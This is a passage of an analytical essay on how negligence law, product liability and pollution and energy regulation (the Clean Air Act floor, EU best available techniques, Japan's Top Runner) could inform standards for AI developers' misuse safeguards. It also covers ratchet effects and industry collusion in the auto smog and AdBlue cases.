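Utter's worry about expertise applies to AI as well. Jurors can understand why a tug needs a radio, but they would struggle to compare two ways of monitoring a model's internal activity. Deference to custom also gives firms fair notice, because a developer can find out much of what its competitors do but cannot predict what a jury will think of its safeguards five years later. Juries also judge a risk only after the harm has occurred, when a chance of 1 in 10,000 no longer seems small.

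The main argument against deference is that the people who pay for a precaution are not always the people it protects. A patient who pays for an eye test, directly or through insurance, is also the person whose sight it may save, and doctors train for years in a profession that is supposed to put patients first. But a filter against biological misuse costs the developer money and mostly protects strangers, who are not its customers and cannot take their business elsewhere. Competitors face the same incentives, so if none of them uses the filter, this may only mean that none would have to pay for most of the damage.

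AI development is therefore technically difficult, as medicine is, but its incentives are more like those in towing. A court could reasonably borrow from *Bolitho*, without adopting *Bolam* in full, by requiring the developer's experts to explain why the common practice is good enough, with figures where they have them. The judge would not have to design a safeguard. Hindsight is also less of a worry if the developer wrote down its reasons at the time, as the Code's documentation measure encourages signatories to do.

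The objection that a developer lacked fair notice is weaker if the developer knew about the better safeguard. If a company tested a filter, found that it stopped nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and did not deploy it, the company could hardly claim to be surprised that a jury criticized the decision.

### Custom and feasibility in product liability

A claimant can also argue that the product was defective, which shifts attention from the company's conduct to the design. The company may then claim its design was state of the art. In American cases the term can mean either that the design matched industry custom or that nothing safer was feasible, and the second claim is much stronger.

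The Texas Supreme Court separated the two in a case about a fishing boat. In May 1973 Samuel Bailey's boat hit a tree stump and threw him into the water. The motor kept running, the boat turned back towards the stump, and the propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor when the driver falls out. In one simple design, a cord connects the driver to a device over the ignition key.

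The seller wanted the jury to know that nobody was selling kill switches for such boats when it assembled and sold this one in March 1973. George Horton had invented one a few months earlier but kept it secret until he obtained a patent in 1974. However, racing boats had used homemade versions for thirty years. The jury did not find the boat defective, but an appeal court ordered a new trial, and the case went to the Supreme Court.

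Writing for the majority in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey*, McGee (1980) held that the jury was entitled to hear this evidence and reinstated the judgment for the seller. He defined the state of the art as the technological environment when the product was made, including scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and the practicalities of implementation. Such evidence helps a jury decide whether a safer design was feasible, but it is not a defence in itself. McGee noted that the case would have been different if the seller had merely tried to show that it followed industry custom.

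This version of the state of the art sets a lower standard than the Code's because it takes cost and practicality into account. It is closer to the standard in the German airbag judgment, which requires a safer design only once that design is ready for production.

Justice Campbell dissented because he thought the majority had accepted evidence of industry custom under another name. The idea of a kill switch was seventy years old, and the boat's manufacturer conceded that he could have made one but had not thought of it. No shop sold kill switches because the industry had not bothered to make them. Campbell thought that admitting their unavailability as evidence that they were not feasible would allow a manufacturer "to set its own standards for liability".

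Campbell's argument is stronger for AI developers than it was for Boatland, which was only a retailer. A company that can train one of the world's most capable models cannot easily excuse the lack of a filter by saying that no supplier sold one. It could still argue that the filter existed only as a research prototype, or that adapting it to millions of users would have taken another year. Those are real limits on feasibility. Evidence that no competitor had built a filter would be similar to the evidence in Boatland that kill switches were not on the market, and a court would need to ask whether the competitors had tried.

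Competitors' practice can also help the claimant here. McGee considered actual use of a safer design at the time of manufacture to be the strongest evidence that the design was feasible. A claimant who shows that one developer ran the filter on all its traffic has answered most objections about cost and speed, at least for companies of similar size.

### An order to be reasonable

Courts can apply open-ended standards to past conduct more easily than they can order a company to meet them in the future. The leading American example concerns LabMD, a medical laboratory where someone installed a file-sharing program on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. This made a file with personal information on 9,300 people available to the program's other users.

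The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, concluded that LabMD's security as a whole was unreasonable. In 2016 it ordered the company to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal data. The order was to last at least twenty years.

In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (Tjoflat, 2018), a federal appeals court cancelled the FTC's order requiring LabMD to maintain a reasonable security program. Tjoflat, writing for the court, assumed without deciding that the FTC was right about LabMD's past negligence, but found the order unenforceable. If the FTC later complained that LabMD lacked a particular security measure, each side would call an expert, and the experts would disagree about whether a reasonable program needed it. The judge could not use the order to decide which expert was right, even though the FTC would have to prove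 its case by clear and convincing evidence. If the judge required the measure anyway, the FTC could return with a second and a third, until the court was managing the business. Tjoflat also thought it might be unconstitutional to fine a company up to $41,484 per violation or per day for disobeying such a vague command.

A regulator can avoid the problem by being more specific. *Appeals Court Curbs FTC's Enforcement of Security Standards* (2018), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called the ruling a "speedbump" for that reason. Tjoflat suggested that the FTC could have ordered LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs.

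An American regulator probably could not order an AI developer to "maintain state-of-the-art safeguards", but it could order the developer to block at least 95 in 100 attacks in a named test. Like any fixed rule, however, that order would go out of date. Over twenty years the test would become useless, and the regulator would have to keep replacing its orders. *LabMD* doesn't bind the AI Office, but the Office would face the same argument between experts if it ordered a provider to use "appropriate" mitigations without saying which.

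### Safety frameworks as evidence of custom

The two judges in *The T.J. Hooper* disagreed about what tug owners customarily did, partly because they had to infer it from the testimony of a few witnesses. A court hearing a case about AI safeguards could start from published safety frameworks, and the state disclosure laws will add to this material.

A claimant could cite competitors' frameworks to show that other companies considered a safeguard necessary and workable, while a developer could cite them to show that it did what most others did. Under American negligence law, a jury could consider both arguments, but neither would be conclusive.

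But a framework records a company's stated plans, and custom depends on what companies actually do. Both lost tows had a radio on the tug, but neither radio worked. Similarly, six frameworks that promise a filter do not prove that six filters are running. The court would also need test results, deployment records and staff testimony. In Illinois, the audit reports could help. If all six frameworks are vague, the court learns almost nothing from them about what the industry considers adequate.

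A developer's own framework can be used against it too. If the developer promised a filter but released the model without one, the promise suggests that it knew about the danger and thought the filter practical. American courts often admit a company's internal rules as evidence, but they generally do not treat a breach of those rules as negligence in itself, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. If they did, developers would have another reason to promise little, in addition to the one the disclosure laws already give them.

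If a developer adds safeguards after an accident, a claimant in an American federal court generally cannot use them to prove negligence or a defect, but can use them to prove that a safer design was feasible if the developer disputes it. This rule protects a developer that responds quickly, as long as it doesn't claim that the safeguards were impossible before the accident.

Early lawsuits over chatbots have raised the more basic question of whether product liability applies to them at all. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide, to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California for negligence and defective design. If cases like these reach a jury,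 the companies' shared practices on conversations about self-harm will be obvious evidence for either side.

These claims concern harm to the product's own users. Someone injured in a biological attack would also have to persuade the court to hold the developer liable for a crime another person committed with its model. The developer would argue that the criminal's choice broke the causal link between the developer's conduct and the injury. That argument is weaker when the missing safeguard was meant to stop such a person, and a framework that describes the threat in detail would make it hard for the developer to call the crime unforeseeable.

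## How a standard based on the best performers rises: pollution and energy law

After an accident, a court decides what careful firms do, using whatever evidence the two sides bring. Pollution and energy regulators have to decide this in advance for a whole industry. Some of the laws they apply therefore prescribe how to identify the best performers and turn their results into a requirement for everyone else. The American, European and Japanese versions have operated long enough to give some evidence of when such a standard rises.

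### The best 12%

Before 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had wide discretion over limits for hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and mercury compounds, but made little use of it. The agency set standards for only seven substances in two decades, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992). In 1990 Congress listed well over a hundred pollutants in the Clean Air Act itself and gave the EPA a formula and a timetable for setting limits.

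The formula is in section 112(d) of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code (2014) as section 7412(d). The EPA sorts polluting plants into categories, such as cement kilns, and sets emission limits for each category. The limits must require the greatest reduction the EPA considers achievable, taking cost into account. But Congress also set a minimum strictness, called the floor. For a new plant, the limit must be at least as strict as what the best-controlled similar plant achieves in practice. For existing plants, it must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of those for which the EPA has emissions data. If a category has fewer than 30 plants, the EPA averages the best five instead.

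Regulators cannot use cost as a reason to weaken the floor. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national air-pollution standards, repeated that rule in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001).

Suppose a category contains 50 plants that emit the same toxic metal. The cleanest 12 per cent, or six plants, set the floor for existing plants.

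| Plant | Emissions (grams per tonne of product) | Part of the best 12%? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Yes |
| B | 3 | Yes |
| C | 3 | Yes |
| D | 4 | Yes |
| E | 5 | Yes |
| F | 7 | Yes |
| G | 8 | No |
| The other 43 | 9 to 40 | No |

The six figures average 4, so an existing plant may emit at most 4 grams per tonne. A new plant may emit at most 2, the level of plant A. Plants A to D already meet the limit for existing plants. E and F have to improve even though their figures helped set the floor, and so do the other 44 plants. The EPA may set a stricter limit of 3 grams for existing plants if it considers that achievable at a reasonable cost.

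The 44 dirtier plants have no influence on the result. If every one of them doubled its emissions, the floor would still be 4.

The act leaves some of the newest equipment out of the average. In categories with 30 or more plants, the EPA ignores any plant that recently reached the "lowest achievable emission rate", a very strict level that American law requires of new plants in areas with polluted air. "Recently" means within 18 months before the EPA proposes the standard or 30 months before it issues the final version, whichever is later. If plant A had fitted its equipment just before the proposal, plant G would take its place and the average would rise from 4 to 5. The exclusion prevents equipment with a short record from setting everyone's limit, but it also slows the tightening of that limit.

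The EPA must review each standard at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary", taking into account developments in practices, processes and control technologies. If the EPA recalculated the average each time, the floor would become stricter without any new invention. After the first round, every plant would emit 4 grams or less, and the best six would emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, an average of 3.3. The next two rounds would lower the average to 3.0 and then 2.8. The limit would keep approaching 2 grams, plant A's level, and would not go below it until a plant emitted less than that.

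The act does not create a nearly automatic ratchet of this kind. Its review clause does not mention the floor, and American courts have held that the EPA need not recalculate it. How far the standard rises after the first round depends on what the agency considers necessary.

A separate provision applies if even the best plants are dangerous. Eight years after setting a standard, the EPA must tighten it if people near the plants still lack an "ample margin of safety". For substances that may cause cancer, it must set a further standard if the most exposed person still faces an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more. The Code has no close equivalent, since each developer sets its own limit.

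### The same formula with 5 to 15 AI developers

With the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's chairs had in mind, the American formula would always use the best five.

| Providers in the field | 12% of the field | Share of the field that the best five make up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 of a firm | 100% |
| 8 | about 1 firm | 63% |
| 10 | 1.2 firms | 50% |
| 15 | 1.8 firms | 33% |

Congress may have switched to a fixed number for small categories because a percentage rule would let one or two firms set the standard for everyone. But if there are only five providers, the best five include all of them, so the standard is the industry average.

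Suppose five providers' filters let through 2, 4, 10, 34 and 40 of every 100 attacks in a common test. A limit set at the average would be 18. The three better providers already comply, and the other two need only get down to nine times the best provider's rate. Worse, a provider can loosen the standard by performing badly. If the1 last provider's rate rises from 40 to 60, the limit rises from 18 to 22, whereas none of the 44 dirtier plants could have raised their limit by polluting more.

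With 15 providers, the weakest ten lose that influence, but each of the top five still accounts for a fifth of the average. The EPA may also distinguish between classes, types and sizes of plant. AI companies would surely ask for the same treatment, such as separate categories for models whose weights anyone can download and models that run only on the developer's servers. If ten providers split into groups of four and six, the smaller group would have fewer than five firms to average.

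The rule for new plants suits AI better. A power station may run for forty years, whereas developers replace their main models far more often. If each new model counted as a new plant, every provider would have to match the best figure, 2 in 100, at its next release. But one firm's result would then bind everyone, and that firm might have reached 2 in 100 by refusing nearly all questions about biology, or its testers might not have tried very hard. The regulator would have to decide whether that firm's model was "similar" to the others.

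### Best available techniques in the EU

European law relies on negotiation over data instead of a formula. The EU's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2010), known as the Industrial Emissions Directive, requires installations such as refineries and cement works to have permits based on "best available techniques". The "best" techniques are those most effective at protecting the environment as a whole, and they are "available" if industry has developed them on a scale that lets the sector use them under economically and technically viable conditions. This availability test is close to the test in the German airbag judgment.

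A technical bureau of the European Commission in Seville organises the work. It brings together member states, industry and environmental groups, and collects emission figures from operating plants. The resulting reference document for each sector describes the techniques in use, current emissions, the techniques the group considered, and any emerging ones. The most important part is the conclusions, which member states vote on in a committee and the Commission then adopts as a binding decision.

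The conclusions usually state a range of emissions that plants achieve with the best available techniques, for example 5 to 20 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of exhaust gas. The range binds a plant only through its permit. A national or local authority sets the permit limit, which under the 2010 directive must normally keep emissions within the range. An authority could therefore set the limit at 20, or higher if the plant's location or technical characteristics made the cost of meeting the range disproportionate to the benefit. Under an amendment adopted in 2024, authorities must set the strictest limit within the range that the plant can achieve. ClientEarth (2025), an environmental law organisation, gives 1 July 2026 as the deadline for putting the amended directive into national law.

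Once the conclusions are published, authorities have four years to update the permits and make sure that plants comply. If the bureau collects data in 2020 and the Commission adopts the conclusions in 2023, a plant could reach the required level in 2027 with techniques that its competitors were using seven years earlier. In AI, that gap would cover several generations of models.

Industry has a large role in this process, as it does in the Code, but regulators and environmental groups also take part. If a company calls a technique impractical, someone will probably point to a plant that already uses it. By contrast, the Code's definition of best practice requires only that providers accept a method.

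The installations covered by the original directive produced about 20% of the EU's air pollutants by mass and about 40% of its greenhouse gases, according to ClientEarth. EU Monitor reports that a 2020 evaluation found the directive had substantially reduced emissions to air, but had less effect on emissions to water. The directive's effect on innovation was harder to assess and seemed positive but limited. Because the directive applies in every member state, evaluators have no comparable group of European plants outside it, so they can't easily separate its effect from that of fuel prices or plant closures.

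### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan had efficiency standards for appliances from about 1980. *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (Arakawa and Akimoto, 2015) reports that the government seldom revised them and set them mostly by negotiating with industry. After the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the government replaced them with the Top Runner programme, which bases future targets on the most efficient product already on sale.

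The official guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), describes the procedure. The government first selects products that are common in Japan, use a lot of energy and have room to improve. With the industry's help, a working group then measures every product on the market and finds the most efficient one. It leaves out special cases, such as custom-made goods, products that a company sells at a loss to improve its image, and designs whose safety is unproven. It also creates separate categories where a single figure would be unfair, since a large television needs more electricity than a small one.

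The group then adds the improvement it expects from new technology and sets a target year three to ten years ahead. The target can therefore exceed anything on sale. For example, the 2010 target for small room air conditioners was 3 to 4% better than the best product of 2005, according to the International Energy Agency's page *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*.

A manufacturer complies if the average rating of the products it ships in a category, weighted by the number of units, reaches the target. With a target of 5.0, a company that ships 60,000 units rated 5.4 and 40,000 rated 4.4 just passes. Averaging makes sense for electricity, because waste in one home and savings in another cancel out. It would be dangerous for safeguards against misuse, because an attacker would choose the developer's weakest model.

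Formal enforcement is mild. The ministry can advise a company that misses a target, publish the advice and finally order the company to follow it. *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances* (2006) describes the penalties as weak but the damage to a manufacturer's reputation as serious. *Japan's Top Runner Programme* reports that the government had taken no enforcement action, because companies had always met or exceeded their targets. Siderius and Nakagami (2012) compare the programme with the EU's product standards in *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS* and doubt that "blame and shame" would work as well on foreign manufacturers or little-known brands.

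### How much did appliances improve?

Most products beat the government's forecasts in the first round. The first four rows below come from AEEC (2006), an Asian centre for energy conservation, and the last row comes from Siderius and Nakagami.

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
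| Video recorders | 1997–2003 | 58.7% | 73.6% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Oil-filled transformers | 1999–2006 | 30.3% | 13.1% |

Siderius and Nakagami blame the poor result for transformers on a shift in the market towards larger models. They also warn that the good results may mean the targets were too easy. Manufacturers sit on the committees that set the targets, and they have little reason to disclose what they are developing in their laboratories.

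Arakawa and Akimoto tried to separate the effect of the targets from progress that would have happened anyway. They compared how fast the electricity use of new air conditioners fell before, during and after each target period. It fell by 0.9% a year in the decade before the programme, 3.4% a year while manufacturers worked towards the first target, and 0.2% a year in the gap before the second. The rate rose to 2.6% a year during the second target period, then dropped to 0.1%.

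A comparison over time has no control group, but two surges that coincide with two targets are hard to explain as chance. Together, the surges and pauses suggest that manufacturers improved their products when a target required it and hardly at all otherwise, so the standard rose in steps, each of which needed a government decision.

The second target was also much more expensive to meet. Arakawa and Akimoto analysed prices from 1984 to 2011, allowing for the usual fall in cost as an industry gains experience. They found no statistically significant price increase from the first target and a 19% increase from the second, about ¥21,000 per unit in 2010. They estimated that, over the period to 2040, the two targets together would save money for every tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, while the second alone would cost ¥26,800 a tonne. The main components had almost reached their technical limits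 by 2006. Under a standard for AI safeguards, early improvements could likewise be cheap and lead regulators to underestimate the cost of later ones.

The figures for air conditioners also depend heavily on the measure. The 67.8% improvement in the table is in cooling per unit of electricity in a test, which implies a 40% cut in electricity for the same cooling. But Arakawa and Akimoto estimate that the electricity used in a typical year fell by 3.4% a year, which adds up to less than 20% by 2004. Part of the gap may arise because the two figures cover somewhat different ranges of products. Still, Japan later revised its test to better reflect actual conditions.

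In *An examination of losses in energy savings after the Japanese Top Runner*, Inoue and Matsumoto (2019) used household survey data and found that families bought more air conditioners and bigger refrigerators, which cancelled the electricity savings from better appliances. Similarly, if an AI developer halved the share of attacks that succeed while the number of attacks tripled, successful attacks would rise by half.

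### What sulphur rules did to invention

The Top Runner studies provide little evidence about what manufacturers would have invented under a different kind of rule. American power stations are a better test, because Congress changed the rule in 1990. From 1978 most new coal-fired plants needed a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. The scrubber had to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide, or only 70% if the plant's emissions were low enough. The 1990 amendments repealed that requirement and introduced tradable permits. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton they emitted and could sell unused permits, so every extra ton removed was worth money.

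*Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, working paper 2001, final version 2003) examined 180 scrubbers that entered service between 1973 and 1997. Of those under the 90% rule, 44% removed exactly 90% and only 17% removed more. Most of the others qualified for the lower requirement. Of the scrubbers from the permit era, 73% removed at least 95%.

Popp wanted to know whether inventors had changed direction too. He counted American patents on sulphur dioxide control and combined them into a stock of knowledge for each year *t*:

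K(t) = Σ e^(−β₁s) × (1 − e^(−β₂(s+1))) × PAT(t−s)

PAT(t−s) is the number of patents granted *s* years earlier. The first factor reduces the weight of old patents as they become obsolete, and the second reflects the time a new idea takes to spread. With his main values, 0.1 for β₁ and 0.25 for β₂, a patent has its greatest effect after four years. He then estimated how this stock affected the performance and running costs of new scrubbers, controlling for regulations and the price of low-sulphur coal, among other things.

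Patents from before 1990 had no detectable effect on how much sulphur dioxide scrubbers removed, but each one cut a typical plant's $3 million annual scrubber running costs by about $4,100. Each patent from the 1990s raised removal by about 0.024 percentage points after four years, and a year's worth of patents added about 1.6 points. Inventors were patenting slightly less by then, so the permits seem to have changed what they worked on rather than how much they invented.

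Popp tested whether the older inventions would have removed more sulphur dioxide if anyone had needed them to. He assumed that patents took 17 years to reach their full effect, and the older ones still made almost no difference. A harder problem is that the plants that chose scrubbers after 1990 may have been the ones that wanted very high removal rates. Plants could switch to low-sulphur coal instead, and more than half of the reductions in 1995 came from switching fuels. The sample also included only 26 plants that chose scrubbers after 1990.

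Even with that doubt, the cluster at exactly 90% suggests that firms rarely go beyond a fixed target. A moving standard should help, but a firm may then hold back an improvement for fear that the regulator will require it. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Popp mentions it but did not test it. Firms can also collude to hold back improvements, as German carmakers did with exhaust cleaning.

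A regulator can avoid relying on firms' current performance by demanding something that nobody yet achieves, which is called technology-forcing regulation. A study of nitrogen oxide control patents from Japan, Germany and the United States, co-written by David Hounshell of Carnegie Mellon University, found that innovation came only after strict rules were in place. This order does not fully prove that the rules caused the innovation, since governments may be more willing to pass strict rules when engineers tell them a solution is near. The regulator also needs a good idea of what is possible. Top Runner's extra 3 to 4% for air conditioners is a cautious form of technology forcing, whereas section 112(d) bases its floor on what plants have already done.

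### Late reviews and old plants

A standard can go unchanged for years even when the law requires regular reviews. According to Popp, American law required a review of the standard for new power plants every four years, yet the 90% removal requirement lasted from 1978 until Congress repealed it in 1990. The average removal rate of new scrubbers hardly changed during that time. The EPA has also missed many of its eight-year deadlines for reviewing hazardous pollutant standards, and environmental groups have sued to make it complete overdue reviews. A late review leaves the old limit in force, which benefits companies that would have to spend money to meet a new one.

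Japan has an advantage here because each target has an end date. The government begins revising the target as that date approaches, or sooner if manufacturers have already met it. Only four officials handled compliance monitoring for 21 products in 2008, as Arakawa and Akimoto note, although industry and outside experts did much of the technical work.

Old plants cause a different kind of delay. Congress thought refitting them would be expensive, so it put most of the burden on new plants. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes that the 1977 amendments exempted older power plants from the new pollution standards. Economists have long criticised this policy because it gives owners a reason to keep old plants running instead of replacing them with cleaner ones. Under Section 112(d), existing plants must also meet a limit, but it may be weaker than the one for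 new plants.

Hosted AI models rarely stay in use long enough to create this problem on the same scale. The greater risk is that a developer calls a new model an update of an old one to keep the older duties. The Clean Air Act deals with a similar trick by treating a change to a plant as a "modification" if it increases emissions by more than a trivial amount. Under a comparable rule for AI, an update could count as a modification if it made the model more capable of causing harm. Models with published weights are more like old power stations, because people can keep running them for years after better safeguards exist.

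### What AI regulators cannot yet measure

All three regimes depend on a quantity, such as grams of mercury, that inspectors can measure in roughly the same way everywhere. The share of attacks that a filter stops, by contrast, depends on who attacks it, how long they try and which jailbreaks they know. A filter that stops 98 in 100 attacks from one testing team may stop only 60 from a better one. Two developers' figures are therefore comparable only if the same people test both models, with the same effort and at about the same time.

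The American and Japanese laws have rules for cases where no good measure exists. Under section 112(h), if the EPA finds it infeasible to set or enforce an emission limit, it can require particular equipment or working practices instead. Top Runner generally leaves out products for which no measurement method exists. The Code has neither kind of rule.

The older regimes also have data that the regulated firms do not control. The EPA can require plants to report emissions, and Popp could do his study because the US government surveys power stations every year and publishes the responses. Japanese manufacturers must display the efficiency of their products, and competitors can buy a refrigerator and test it. The AI Office receives each signatory's Model Report, but outside researchers do not automatically see it, and they cannot test a safeguard that the developer uses only on internal models.

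The small number of AI developers is a harder problem, and better tests would not solve it. A few bad measurements or one uncooperative owner make little difference to the average of 50 plants, but with only five developers, either could determine what the law requires. A regulator could rely less on these developers by also counting safeguards that universities or government institutes have demonstrated, as the Code's definition of the state of the art already allows.

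Since 1987, as Popp describes, applicants for certain American air-pollution permits have had to start with the most stringent control technology available. They can reject it only by showing it is technically or economically infeasible, and must then consider the next most stringent, until they reach one they cannot rule out. This procedure requires neither an average nor many firms. Before then, applicants could start with their own choice and argue against the alternatives.

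The Code's documentation rules resemble the earlier approach, because a provider does not have to list the better safeguards it rejected. Under the later approach, a developer that relied on refusal training would first have to explain why it could not use a separate filter. The AI Office would still need to know which safeguards exist and roughly which are stronger, and a public register of state-of-the-art measures could provide that information.

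## Why a standard set by the leading firms can stall

An AI developer with only four competitors can change the standard by what it does, and its managers know this. Before adding a safeguard, they have reason to ask whether the AI Office or a court will later hold the company to it, and whether competitors will have to add it too.

### The cost of going first

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed a similar problem in economic planning. Planners base an enterprise's next target partly on its current performance, so a better result earns a higher reward now but leads to a more ambitious target later. This ratchet effect gives the enterprise a reason to hold back.

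The strength of the effect depends on how closely the target follows performance. Suppose a firm gains an amount b for each point by which it beats the standard in a year, perhaps because customers trust it more, and loses b for each point by which it falls short. Each year the regulator raises the standard by a share λ of the firm's lead. An extra point today earns b, but it raises next year's standard by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. At an interest rate of r, the later losses add up to bλ/(r + λ). The firm is left with

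b × r/(r + λ)

for its extra point. With an interest rate of 10% and a regulator that closes half the gap each year, the firm keeps only a sixth of b. If the regulator instead follows the average of five firms, one firm's extra point moves the standard a fifth as far, and the firm keeps five-sixths. A standard that follows the single best performer responds most to an improvement, but it also gives that performer the least reason to make one.

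An AI developer may face the problem in a cruder form, because a standard can oblige it to keep a safeguard that it would rather drop. Take a developer with 10 million paying customers and a new filter that costs $2 per customer a year, or $20 million in total. In the first year the filter brings in $25 million of extra business from customers who want it. There is an even chance that this demand will continue for four more years and an even chance that it will fall to $5 million a year. (The figures are invented, and the calculation ignores interest.)

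If the developer can switch the filter off at any time, it earns $5 million in the first year. It earns another $20 million if demand continues, and nothing more if demand falls and it drops the filter. Its expected gain is $15 million. But if using the filter makes it compulsory, the developer must keep it even when demand falls, and then loses $15 million a year for four years. Its expected loss is then $15 million, so it never introduces the filter. With these figures, the developer would introduce the filter only if it thought the chance of the filter becoming compulsory was below one half.

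Under the Code, the standard is probably most likely to stall for testing methods, because providers must match the state of the art when they evaluate a model. A company that publishes an expensive new laboratory study may have to repeat it for every later model, which gives it a reason not to publish. The risk is lower for safeguards, which only have to be "appropriate". The American disclosure laws carry the same risk, because a developer's stronger promises bind only that developer.

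Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) studied workers who hide how productive they are because employers may respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. In the experiment, competition in the labour market almost eliminated this effect, which was substantial without it. A worker who reveals a talent can presumably take it to another employer. An AI developer cannot easily take a better safeguard to another regulator, but customers willing to pay for safety might protect the developer in a similar way.

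### The profit in a rule that rivals must follow

A leading firm may still want the standard to rise if its competitors would pay more to meet it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable even if the rivals survive, and it doesn't require the firm to lose money first. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which could exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that promotes it.

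The model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. When the competitors' costs rise, they produce less and the market price goes up. Raising their costs is profitable for the dominant firm if, at its existing output, the price rises by more than its own average cost does. The size of the price increase depends partly on how sensitive customers are to price. Nearly all of the competitors' extra cost per unit is passed on if customers will buy at almost any price, and almost none is if they would leave at the slightest increase.

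Suppose the regulator can require every firm to use the developer's new filter from the second year, the market price rises by half of the competitors' extra cost per customer, and the developer keeps its 10 million customers. A price rise of 50 cents would then bring the developer an extra $5 million a year, or $20 million over the four remaining years.

| Who must use the filter from year two | Competitors' extra cost per customer | Price rise per customer | Leader's expected result over five years |
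|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None | Gain of $15 million |
| The leader alone | None | None | Loss of $15 million |
| Everyone | $0.50 | $0.25 | Loss of $5 million |
| Everyone | $1 | $0.50 | Gain of $5 million |
| Everyone | $6 | $3 | Gain of $105 million |

The ratchet effect deters the leader from introducing the filter if only the leader would have to keep it, or if competitors can copy it for 50 cents per customer. If copying costs them $1, the leader introduces the filter but would prefer that the regulator not require it. If copying costs $6, the leader has good reason to campaign for a rule, because the rule would raise the price by more than the $2 that the filter costs the leader. It would profit from the rule even if no customer cared about the filter.

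Good safeguards may not spread by themselves. A safeguard that every firm can copy cheaply makes the best general standard, but it gives the leading firm the smallest advantage. The leader also gains less if customers can easily switch to a model outside the rules, such as one whose weights they can download.

Salop and Scheffman add that a cost increase that hits every firm equally can raise the whole industry's profits. This requires that newcomers find it hard to enter, that customers are not very sensitive to price, and that the increase raises the cost of each additional unit more than the average cost. Large AI developers might therefore support a demanding standard together. Their motive would not make the standard bad, because a filter protects strangers regardless of why a developer promotes it. But a rule that mainly required expensive reports would raise rivals' costs just as effectively,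 so a regulator should ask what the proposed requirement does for safety.

Both calculations assume that each firm decides alone. But the firms can also agree that none of them will be the first to adopt a stronger safeguard, which removes the risk that one of them will show the regulator it is possible.

### The American smog case

On 10 January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduces air pollution from cars. TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the federal government had encouraged the companies to work together on this equipment and now accused them of using that cooperation to delay it.

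One example is a device that feeds unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine. General Motors developed it, and it cost the consumer $5 to $10. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), joined by fourteen other states, alleged that automakers agreed in 1961 to delay the device outside California until the 1963 models. According to the complaint, they could have installed it nationally a year earlier, and at least some were willing to do so if no industry-wide agreement prevented them.

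The states also alleged that in late 1962 and 1963 the companies agreed to delay an improvement to the device. California's pollution board had already indicated that it would require the improvement. If the allegation was true, the companies were responding to much the same incentive as the developer in the example, but their agreement removed the risk that one of them would adopt the improvement first. They would have created the lagging industry that Hand worried about in *The T.J. Hooper*.

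Outside firms could upset such an arrangement. According to TIME, the Justice Department claimed that car executives had falsely said it was technologically impossible to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models. The department said the companies then fitted them only because firms outside the car industry had developed similar devices. The companies denied any wrongdoing, and Chrysler complained that the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government said it wanted.

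No court decided whether the allegations were true. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without returning an indictment, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970). After eight months of negotiation, the government settled for a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. The district court entered it on 29 October 1969, and the Supreme Court affirmed in March 1970. The companies admitted nothing. Local governments and others seeking damages asked for an admission of liability, but the companies would not have settled on that condition. In a later private suit, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. The case is therefore good evidence that regulators should watch for such agreements, but weaker evidence of how much pollution this one caused.

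### The diesel case

The European Commission found against German carmakers in July 2021. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills, which drivers dislike.

According to the European Commission's closing letter, *Case AT.40178* (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills from June 2009 to October 2014. They also exchanged information on how much AdBlue they assumed an average car would use. The Commission, as quoted by DieselNet, said this was harmful because it "removed the uncertainty" about each other's plans to clean exhaust beyond the legal requirement. Each then had less reason to fear that a competitor would sell a noticeably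 cleaner car.

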